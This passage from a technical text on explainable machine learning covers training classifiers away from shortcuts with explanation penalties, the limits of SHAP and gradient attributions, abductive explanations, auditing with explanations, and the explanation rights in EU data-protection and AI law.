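The first term rewards right answers, the second penalises sensitivity to the marked features, and the third is a standard penalty on large parameters. No term rewards large gradients on relevant features, because a good classifier's gradient can be close to zero far from the decision boundary, as with the age of the 84-year-old applicant. Summing over classes has the odd side effect that the second term vanishes for a case on which the classifier is exactly undecided. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the first, the inner derivative is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the two logits, which is zero when $p = 1/2$.

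Developers can't choose $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data if those data contain the same shortcut, since a classifier that uses the shortcut would score highest. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms have about the same size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value the network learned nothing about the task.

The method was tested on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images but only 55% accurate on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for digits without squares.

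Marking features takes work, but not every training example needs it. In a toy task that two different rules could solve, networks always learned the same rule. Marking the pixels that rule used in about 1,000 images (5% of the data) made the networks learn the other rule. Marking 50 images was enough if every training step included some of them.

When nobody knows what the shortcuts are, Ross and colleagues suggest training a network, marking the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, training another network, and repeating. An expert then chooses among the networks, which use different features. On the digits, the second network already avoided the squares. But the procedure can't distinguish shortcuts from genuine reasons, so it can penalise either.

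### A zero penalty with the shortcut still in use

Ross and colleagues reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. But a gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of a case. Let $t$ be the brightness of the metal token, with 0 for no token and 1 for a fully visible one, and suppose a network computes the probability of pneumonia as

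$$f(t) = 0.1 + 0.8\,(3t^2 - 2t^3).$$

The output is 0.1 without the token and 0.9 with it, so the network relies on it completely. The gradient with respect to the token's visibility $t$ is $4.8\,t(1-t)$, which is zero both when the token is absent ($t=0$) and when it is fully visible ($t=1$). The explanation penalty is therefore zero if every training image has either no token or a fully visible one.

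Heo, Piratla and colleagues showed in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) that trained networks can do something similar. On a two-dimensional task, the gradient penalty produced a classifier that was insensitive to the irrelevant feature at the training points but still depended on it overall. A strong penalty on the parameters fixed this by smoothing the classifier, but such smoothing can also stop a network from learning the relevant features.

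Their alternative varies the irrelevant features during training and requires the right answer for the worst variation found. In the example, setting $t$ to 0 and 1 for the same patient would immediately show that the network uses $t$. The method chooses which inputs to vary using the same marks as the gradient penalty. On a harder version of the digits task, where the misleading cue filled half of the image, accuracy on the worst digit was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 51.4% with varied inputs and 95.8% with both. Varying the inputs alone has trouble when many features are irrelevant, because the worst variation becomes too hard to find.

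*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) instead penalises the largest gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of each training case. For the token, a neighbourhood of radius 0.5 would include $t=0.5$, where the gradient is 1.2, so the penalty would no longer be zero. On the paper's version of the digits with grey squares, accuracy on the worst group was 85.4% with the original penalty and 94.7% with the strictest form of this method.

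A penalty can also do harm. Heo and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions in which about half of the harmless lesions and none of the cancerous ones had a coloured patch next to them. Penalising gradients on the patch raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Combining the penalty with varied inputs gave 69.6% on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers.

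### Does a better explanation mean a better classifier?

Early evidence suggested that the benefit might not come from better explanations. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, recount that training models to attend to image regions people had highlighted improved their answers to questions about images, but that training with random highlights did too. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found that how far training moved attributions towards expert-marked features did not correspond strongly to how well the models did on shifted data.

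In *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied explanation-guided learning with planted shortcuts. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained convolutional networks (ResNet18) and vision transformers to recognise the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image, and it matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A mask of the clothing served as the correct explanation.

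They added one of four objectives from VisFIS to the ordinary training loss. The first two change the input, and the last two constrain a gradient map:

| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify the clothing correctly when it stands alone on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Give every class the same probability when a disc covers the clothing |
| Invariance | Keep attribution outside the mask low |
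| Alignment | Make the attribution map match the mask |

The test images had randomly assigned shortcuts. Changing the input raised accuracy on them by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and nearly all of that gain came from sufficiency, since uncertainty rarely helped. Constraining the attribution map raised the share of attribution inside the mask by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

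Separate tests on images with only the clothing or only the shortcut support this. Sufficiency most reliably shifted the networks from using the shortcut to using the clothing, at least for patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Accuracy on images with the original shortcut often fell, as it should when a network stops using a cue that still predicts the class in those images. A developer who looked only at that accuracy might reject a successful repair.

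Sufficiency gave weaker and less consistent gains on colour casts than on patches or backgrounds. Cutting out the clothing removes a patch or a background, but a cast also tints the clothing, so the shortcut remains in the cut-out image and can still predict the class. Constraining the map came closer to matching sufficiency here, though its gains were small too. This makes sense, because a network can read the tint from pixels inside the mask, where the constraint allows attribution. A more direct repair would be to tint the training images at random, which requires knowing that colour is the problem but doesn't require a mask.

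### An explanation that has become a target

A clean heat map is evidence against a shortcut only if classifiers that use the shortcut tend to have worse maps. Suppose that 90% of classifiers that ignore the token have clean maps, but only 10% of those that use it do. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, a clean map makes it 90% likely that the classifier ignores the token. If developers then penalise bad maps during training until 95% of both kinds have clean ones, a clean map leaves that probability at 50%. The penalty may still have improved some classifiers, but a clean map no longer helps to identify them.

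Dembinsky and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Their results fit this description, because training constrained a gradient map and the improvement carried over to other gradient-based maps but much less to LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. If the networks had just switched to the clothing, all the faithful methods should have shown it.

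They also measured faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked features and comparing the effects. For ResNet18 with the strongest patch shortcut, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and agreement with the mask, but made the explanations less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour. Part of the drop may have a more harmless cause. A network that uses the whole shape of a shirt is harder to explain than one that relies on a single patch, because removing any one region doesn't change its answer. Sufficiency often lowered faithfulness too, although it doesn't constrain the map.

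Testing the repaired classifier with a different explainer helps only if that explainer doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Changing which examples contain the shortcut and checking the classifier's outputs is safer, because the penalty on the explanation map doesn't directly reward passing that test.

### Fresh cases after the repair

Behavioural tests lose their value in a similar way when developers use them to design a repair. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that repeatedly using the same held-out data to guide decisions can easily lead to overfitting to those data, even though no model trains on them. For example, suppose a developer tests 20 repaired networks, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 200 cases. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the errors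 are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average, but it will average only 80% on new cases.

This may have affected Dembinsky and colleagues as well. According to their main text, they chose among five values of $\lambda$ by accuracy on the same test images for which they report the gains, although an appendix mentions a validation set. All the gains could therefore be somewhat too high. The comparison between the objectives should be less affected, because they tried five values for each.

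Training on cases like those in the test is riskier still. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained BERT models on CheckList tests and then tested them on new cases of three kinds: from conditions covered in training, from a condition left out of training, and from a whole group of related conditions left out. The scores below combine the share of tests passed with performance on ordinary data, for models trained on a mixture of ordinary and test cases:

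| Task | Before the repair | Covered conditions | Condition left out | Group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

The training appeared very successful on all three tasks when tested on new cases from the conditions it covered. For reading comprehension, none of the improvement carried over to conditions it left out.

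Some of the gain probably came from recognising the templates. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Natalie lying to Sophia?" and "Is Sophia lying to Natalie?" are not. A model trained on only one of these templates can learn to give every pair with swapped names the same label, which makes it fail on the other template.

Training only on the test cases could also ruin a model. One reading model did well on the tests its training covered, but its share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. After a repair, developers should therefore repeat the ordinary test, run new dedicated tests, and test conditions not used in the repair.

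For the Article 6 networks, Steging and colleagues used the same test sets before and after tailoring. This probably did little harm, because they designed the tailored data from the five issues instead of from individual test cases, and they regenerated everything for each of the 100 repetitions. But a new random draw doesn't always produce new test cases. For the age-gender test of the welfare benefit, it would produce the same 40 combinations. After a repair based on that test, a tester should use ages that were in neither the old test nor the new training data.

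## What each approach can certify

A developer who has repaired and retested a classifier usually has to tell somebody else, such as a benefits office or a regulator, what the evidence establishes. Each kind of evidence supports a different statement:

| Evidence | Statement it supports | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Compared with this background, the method divides the output among the features like this." | The named method, score and background. Claims about other cases also need a known limit on how complicated the model is. |
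| Abductive explanation (a minimal set of feature values that fixes the decision) | "Every case with these values gets this decision." | Someone checked the model itself, not a sample of its outputs. |
| Test on every possible case | "The model follows the written rule." | The cases are finite in number and the rule is written down correctly. |
| $n$ random cases without a failure | "The failure rate on such cases is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence." | The cases are independent and drawn like those the claim covers. |
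| One wrong answer | "The model does not follow the rule." | Nobody disputes the correct answer. |
| Two cases that differ in one feature and get different decisions | "The decision can depend on this feature." | Nothing else changed. |

### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

People who read an attribution usually want to know something about other cases, such as whether a little more capital would help or hurt an applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions can fail to answer such questions any better than random guessing. Their result covers methods with two properties:

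- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output's difference from the baseline or background average.
- Linearity: if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The third condition is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near one case doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't.

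An example with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose capital is evenly spread between £0 and £10,000, and two models both output 0.6 for an applicant with £2,000. Between £1,000 and £3,000, the first model's output rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7, while the second's falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Everywhere else both output 0.35. Each model then has an average output of $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.35 = 0.40$, so capital gets a Shapley value of $+0.2$ in both. If both models output 0.85 elsewhere, the average is 0.80 and capital gets $-0.2$ in both. The attribution depends on the model's outputs for people with very different amounts of capital, and it doesn't show whether another £100 would help this applicant. With more features, one can build such a function for each and add them up, a step that uses linearity.

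Suppose a user has some rule for deciding from an attribution whether more capital helps. The two models have the same attribution, so the user answers "it helps" with the same probability $q$ for both. The user is right with probability $q$ about the first model and $1-q$ about the second. Whatever the rule, these probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

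This result concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be useful for the networks people actually train, and relevance patching did help Zhong and colleagues' predictors. But anyone who certifies a model has to rule out the bad case, which they can't do from the attribution alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Here, two runs of each model are enough. Between £1,900 and £2,100, the first model's output rises from 0.59 to 0.61, while the second's falls from 0.61 to 0.59.

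*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result showing that attributions can fail even on very simple functions that contain just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. For the benefit's distance condition, distance and patient type would share one score, which would indicate that they belong together but not how they combine.

### What else the user has to know

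Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examined which additional knowledge makes an explanation useful. Suppose a user knows what class of models a classifier belongs to and has seen its output for one case. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs, on a random sample of other cases, that was possible before. Their results for data in tables include these:

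| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even if the gradient has a known maximum | There is a known limit on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth | The depth has a known limit |
| Anchor (a rule that gives the same decision for a stated share of the cases it covers) | Decision trees of any depth, if the share is below 100% | The depth has a known limit, or the share is 100% |
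| Counterfactual (a case with a different decision) | Decision trees of any depth, continuous functions | The tree's depth has a known limit, or no case with a different decision is nearer |

For example, suppose the gradient for some feature is 0.4 per unit, and that gradient can't change by more than 0.2 for each unit the feature moves. Raising the feature by $h$ units then changes the output by $0.4h$, give or take at most $0.1h^2$. A one-unit increase raises the output by between 0.3 and 0.5, and any increase of less than 4 units is certain to raise it. Without the limit, the gradient guarantees nothing about the effect of an increase, however small. The limit can't be determined from the gradient at one point, so it has to come from the way the network was built or from a separate analysis.

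More explanations don't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues proved that if one explanation from these methods is uninformative, so is any finite number (for imperfect anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). Their standard is strict in that it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations could support probable conclusions. But an explanation only has to exclude some behaviour in a tiny region around the case to count as informative.

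### When a zero means that a feature is unused

Auditors often want to certify that a model does not use some feature, such as ethnicity. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) showed that a model can use a feature even if its SHAP values are zero in all of the many cases an auditor checks.

Here is a small example. Two features can each be low, middle or high, but only the four combinations marked with an asterisk occur in real data, equally often. The entries are the model's outputs:

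| | Feature 1 low | Feature 1 middle | Feature 1 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 high | 0 | 1/3 * | 1 |
| Feature 2 middle | 2/3 * | 2/3 | 1/3 * |
| Feature 2 low | 0 | 1/3 * | 1 |

The middle row has two real cases that differ only in feature 1. With a threshold of one half, the model accepts one and refuses the other, so it clearly uses feature 1. Now take the case on the left of that row. The average output over the real data is 5/12. With only feature 1 in place, and the other filled in independently, the average is 4/12. With only feature 2 in place it is 7/12, and with both it is 8/12. The Shapley value of feature 1 is therefore

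$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{4}{12} - \tfrac{5}{12}\Bigr) + \tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{8}{12} - \tfrac{7}{12}\Bigr) = 0,$$

and the same calculation gives 0 for the other three real cases. The outputs for combinations that never occur hide the dependence. For those combinations themselves, the values aren't all zero. The top left corner, for example, gets $-\tfrac14$.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero for every combination of values that each appear in the data, even if not together, then the model's output doesn't depend on feature 1 for any of those combinations. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values. This produces artificial cases, but this guarantee depends on them.

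Real calculations rarely give exact zeros. A small average over the shuffled data shows that the feature's typical effect is small, but the feature may still decide some people's cases, as with gender in the welfare benefit.

### Sets of values that fix a decision

The exceptions in Günther and colleagues' table, a rule with no exceptions and a truly nearest counterfactual, both guarantee something about a whole region of cases. Formal explanations aim for this kind of guarantee from the start. As Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define it, an abductive explanation of the decision $\kappa(v)$ about a case $v$ is a set $X$ of features such that

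$$\text{for every case } x:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = \kappa(v),$$

and no feature can be dropped from $X$ without breaking this. The values in the set force the decision, whatever the values of all the other features.

If a classifier applies the welfare benefit rules perfectly, the abductive explanation for the woman of 84 whose husband is an out-patient 74 miles away contains ten features: her age, the four contributions she has paid, that she is the patient's spouse, that she isn't absent, her capital, the distance and the patient type. It leaves out the unpaid contribution and the 52 noise features. It also leaves out her gender, because both men and women are old enough at 84. For a woman of 62 with the same file, gender would be an eleventh feature, because a man of 62 would not qualify.

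Refusals usually have shorter explanations. If an applicant has £5,000 and is also abroad, {capital} is one abductive explanation and {absence} is another, since either fact is enough for a refusal. An explanation has to cover these same sets to be recourse-valid. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if they were free to vary, and it always contains at least one feature from each abductive explanation. For this applicant it is {capital, absence}.

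An abductive explanation can expose an unsound rationale directly. If the explanation for the 84-year-old woman leaves out her age, the network would also accept a 20-year-old woman with the same values for the listed features. If the explanation lists exactly the ten features above, the network is right about everyone who shares those ten values, but may still be wrong about applicants with other values.

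### The case against Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. They found that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. In their example, a classifier with four yes-or-no features outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. It stays 0 if only feature 1 changes, so the only abductive explanation is {2, 3, 4} and feature 1 is irrelevant. But if all combinations of feature values are equally common, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, which is larger in absolute value than the −0.120 of each other feature.

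To see how common this is, they went through all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes-or-no features and all 16 cases for each:

| Problem | Share of classifiers with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature gets a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute value of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

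For a typical decision, the first column overstates how common the problem is, and the second is a better guide. Most of these classifiers are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train. Still, even 10% is far too high for the ranking to serve as a guarantee.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give an even simpler example, with numerical outputs. The model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Otherwise it outputs 3/2 if feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 if not. When both features are 1, feature 1 alone fixes the output, but its Shapley value is $\tfrac12(1 - \tfrac34) + \tfrac12(1 - \tfrac54) = 0$, while feature 2 gets ¼. They conclude that researchers ought to reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP.

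One defence of Shapley values is that they measure something other than relevance. In the four-feature example, the classifier does use feature 1, because it can output 1 only when that feature is 0. Learning that the feature is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value of 0.172 correctly reflects this, and its positive sign shows that the feature counts against the actual output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence based on signs because feature 1 neither keeps the output at 0 nor helps to change it. They also found that in 11.7% of the classifiers, irrelevant features outrank a relevant one with the same sign.

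The critique makes a convincing case that a SHAP ranking shouldn't be read as a list of the reasons for a decision, but it doesn't show that the values are wrong as averages over a background. One of the critical papers, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), attributes the fault entirely to how the value of a coalition of features is defined, not to Shapley's rule for dividing the total.

Létoffé and colleagues therefore keep Shapley's rule but score a coalition 1 if its values fix the decision and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, features 2, 3 and 4 get ⅓ each and feature 1 gets 0. In the second example, feature 1 gets the entire score. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

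The corrected scores still don't show how features combine. In the three classifiers with the same bar chart (one with the correct distance rule, one with the inverted rule and one that adds points), it takes both distance and patient type to determine the output for any applicant, so both features always get a corrected score of ½. The corrected scores also lack the signs that distinguished the correct rule from its inverse in ordinary SHAP values. Abductive explanations do distinguish them if one writes out the values and the decision, because "near and in-patient, therefore eligible" is correct and "near and in-patient, therefore refused" is not.

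### What an exact explanation costs

The guarantee requires checking every case that shares the listed values. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) note in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that, without assumptions about the model, this can mean running the model on exponentially many cases. For the 84-year-old woman, 54 features remain free. Even if each could take only two values, there would be $2^{54}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$, cases to check. At a million per second, that would take about 570 years.

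Methods that read the model's parameters can avoid this for some kinds of model. According to Létoffé and colleagues, there are fast algorithms for several families of classifiers, but not for complex models in general. For those, their tool nuSHAP checks a sample of the model's inputs and outputs instead. On a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, it took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP. But its results are guaranteed only for the cases in the sample. For example, if every applicant in a sample were over 65, an explanation could leave out age even though the model uses it.

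The comparison also measured how far the two tools agreed on the five most important features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small iris dataset to 0.00 on the digits. The zero doesn't necessarily mean that either tool is wrong, because a digit image has hundreds of pixels, many of them nearly interchangeable, and two reasonable methods could easily pick different ones.

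Another way to reduce the computation is to accept a few exceptions. Blanc, Lange and Tan look for a small set of features that fixes the decision in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases with the same values for those features. Their algorithm only needs to run the model, and for most cases it finds such a set in a manageable number of runs, assuming yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely. Anyone can check the result by filling in the other features at random. If the decision stays the same in 300 variants, the fraction of exceptions is probably below 1%. Because the explanation is verified with a behavioural test, it has the same weakness as other such tests. A network that refuses the woman only when ten particular noise features all equal 1 would do so in one of 1,024 variants, and 300 runs would probably miss it.

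Finding a truly nearest counterfactual can also take many model runs. If "nearest" means changing the fewest features, a search can try all single changes, then all pairs, and so on. With 64 yes-or-no features and a nearest counterfactual that needs three changes, this takes up to $64 + 2{,}016 + 41{,}664 = 43{,}744$ runs. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, found a method that can need far fewer runs if the model is monotone, meaning that raising a feature never changes the decision from yes to no. The welfare benefit isn't monotone because of its distance condition. Günther and colleagues point out that practical tools use heuristic searches, which don't guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual.

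### When a test is a proof

If a classifier has a finite number of possible inputs, testing it on all of them proves what it does. The Dutch tort law domain has 1,024 cases, which a small network can process in well under a second. If the network gives the correct answer for all of them, it follows the formalised law, and no explanation could make that more certain. The remaining risks lie outside the network. The formalisation may misstate the law, an official may enter the facts of a case wrongly, or someone may replace the network after the test.

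The welfare benefit shows how much the number of inputs affects what one can prove. Suppose age and distance run from 0 to 100 and capital from £0 to £10,000, all in whole numbers. The 12 relevant features then have about $5.2 \times 10^{10}$ combinations, which take around 15 hours to check at a million per second. An office could therefore prove that a network with these 12 inputs applies the benefit correctly. Adding 52 noise features, even with only two values each, multiplies the number of cases by $4.5 \times 10^{15}$, which makes them too many to check. Bench-Capon found that the noise did little harm to accuracy, but removing inputs that the rule doesn't mention is still worth the effort because it can make such a proof feasible.

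When a full run is impossible, a random sample without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. But a single failure is enough to refute the claim that the network always applies a condition. If it accepts a woman of 50 who meets all the other conditions, it doesn't apply the age condition to everyone. That failure doesn't show how often this happens, so it wouldn't refute a weaker claim, such as "at most 1% of decisions are wrong".

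Claims about whether a network uses a feature have the same asymmetry. If changing only the woman's postcode reverses the decision, that one pair proves the network uses the postcode. But if the decision stays the same in a thousand such pairs, the network may still use the postcode for other applicants.

### How much explanations help an auditor

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines whether an auditor needs fewer queries to determine if a model uses a given feature when each decision comes with an explanation. The auditor submits cases, and the model's owner returns a decision and a truthful explanation for each. The auditor knows the type of model but not its parameters.

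The simplest approach needs no explanations. The auditor submits random pairs of cases that differ only in the feature in question and looks for a pair that receives different decisions. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs would receive different decisions, finding one with probability $1-\delta$ takes about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$ pairs. With a share of 1% and a probability of 95%, that is about 300 pairs.

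A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so a single query that returns a counterfactual explanation can show which features it uses. Suppose the classifier accepts a case if $3x_1 + 4x_2 + 0x_3 > 10$, and the auditor submits $(5, 5, 7)$. The classifier accepts it, and the explanation gives the nearest refused case, $(2, 1, 7)$. The two cases differ by $(3, 4, 0)$, which is proportional to the weights because the shortest path to the boundary is always perpendicular to it. The third feature didn't change, so its weight is zero and the classifier never uses it.

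Anchors can be much less helpful. An anchor gives the auditor a region in which the decision is the same, but that region may contain only cases whose decision the auditor could already have inferred. Suppose the threshold is zero. If the classifier accepts $(1, 2)$, it must also accept $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$, since doubling or tripling every feature can't change the sign of the total. An anchor that consists of such cases is truthful and adds nothing. In the worst case, the number of queries therefore grows in the same way as without explanations:

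| What the auditor receives | Kind of model | Order of the number of queries, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on random pairs | Any | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \log \frac{1}{\delta}$ |
| Decisions on well-chosen cases | Linear, $d$ features | $d \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ |
| Decisions and anchors | Linear, $d$ features | $d \log \frac{2c}{\varepsilon}$, with a constant $c$ for each $d$ |
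| Decisions and nearest counterfactuals | Linear | 1 |
| Decisions and the path through the tree | Decision tree | Number of nodes in the tree |

In experiments on standard datasets, typical anchors reduced the number of queries significantly, and auditing a decision tree took far fewer queries than it had nodes. The table also shows the value of choosing cases well. If only 0.01% of pairs reveal the feature instead of 1%, random testing takes 100 times as many pairs, but learning the weights from well-chosen cases takes only about twice as many queries.

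The single-query result depends on knowing that the model is linear. Without that knowledge, the nearest refused case to the woman of 84 might differ from hers only in capital, which would prove that the network uses capital but leave open whether it uses age. The auditor of a linear classifier also faces a problem of secrecy rather than opacity, since anyone could read the weights if the owner allowed it.

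The result also depends on the model's owner being honest. Whoever controls a model can make its explanations misleading, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proved that checking them from outside can take a prohibitive number of queries. Testing only a model's outputs can't rule out behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden.

### What European law asks for

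Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to an automated decision the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment.

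The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

A counterfactual edit fits this suggestion closely. The company can change the customer's income, rerun the actual model and report the income at which the decision changes. If several facts each force the refusal, the company should report a change that covers all of them. A SHAP chart is weaker evidence here because, as the example with capital showed, it doesn't show what a change would do. A plausible summary that nobody has checked against the model doesn't establish which principles were "actually applied".

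Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess eligibility for public benefits, even if an official makes the final decision. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check the amended text.

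The system's role depends on what officials do with its output, so no analysis of the network can establish it. An office would need records of how often officials depart from the recommendation and what else they look at. For the main elements of the decision, an abductive explanation would be ideal if someone can compute it, because it lists facts that force the model's output. Otherwise, the office can edit the facts it intends to cite, one at a time and together, and confirm that the output changes.

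Neither right requires the explanation to show that the rationale is sound. Suppose an office tells a woman that the system recommended refusal because she lives 80 miles from the hospital, although her husband is an out-patient. The explanation may be entirely faithful, and it gives her good grounds to challenge the decision.
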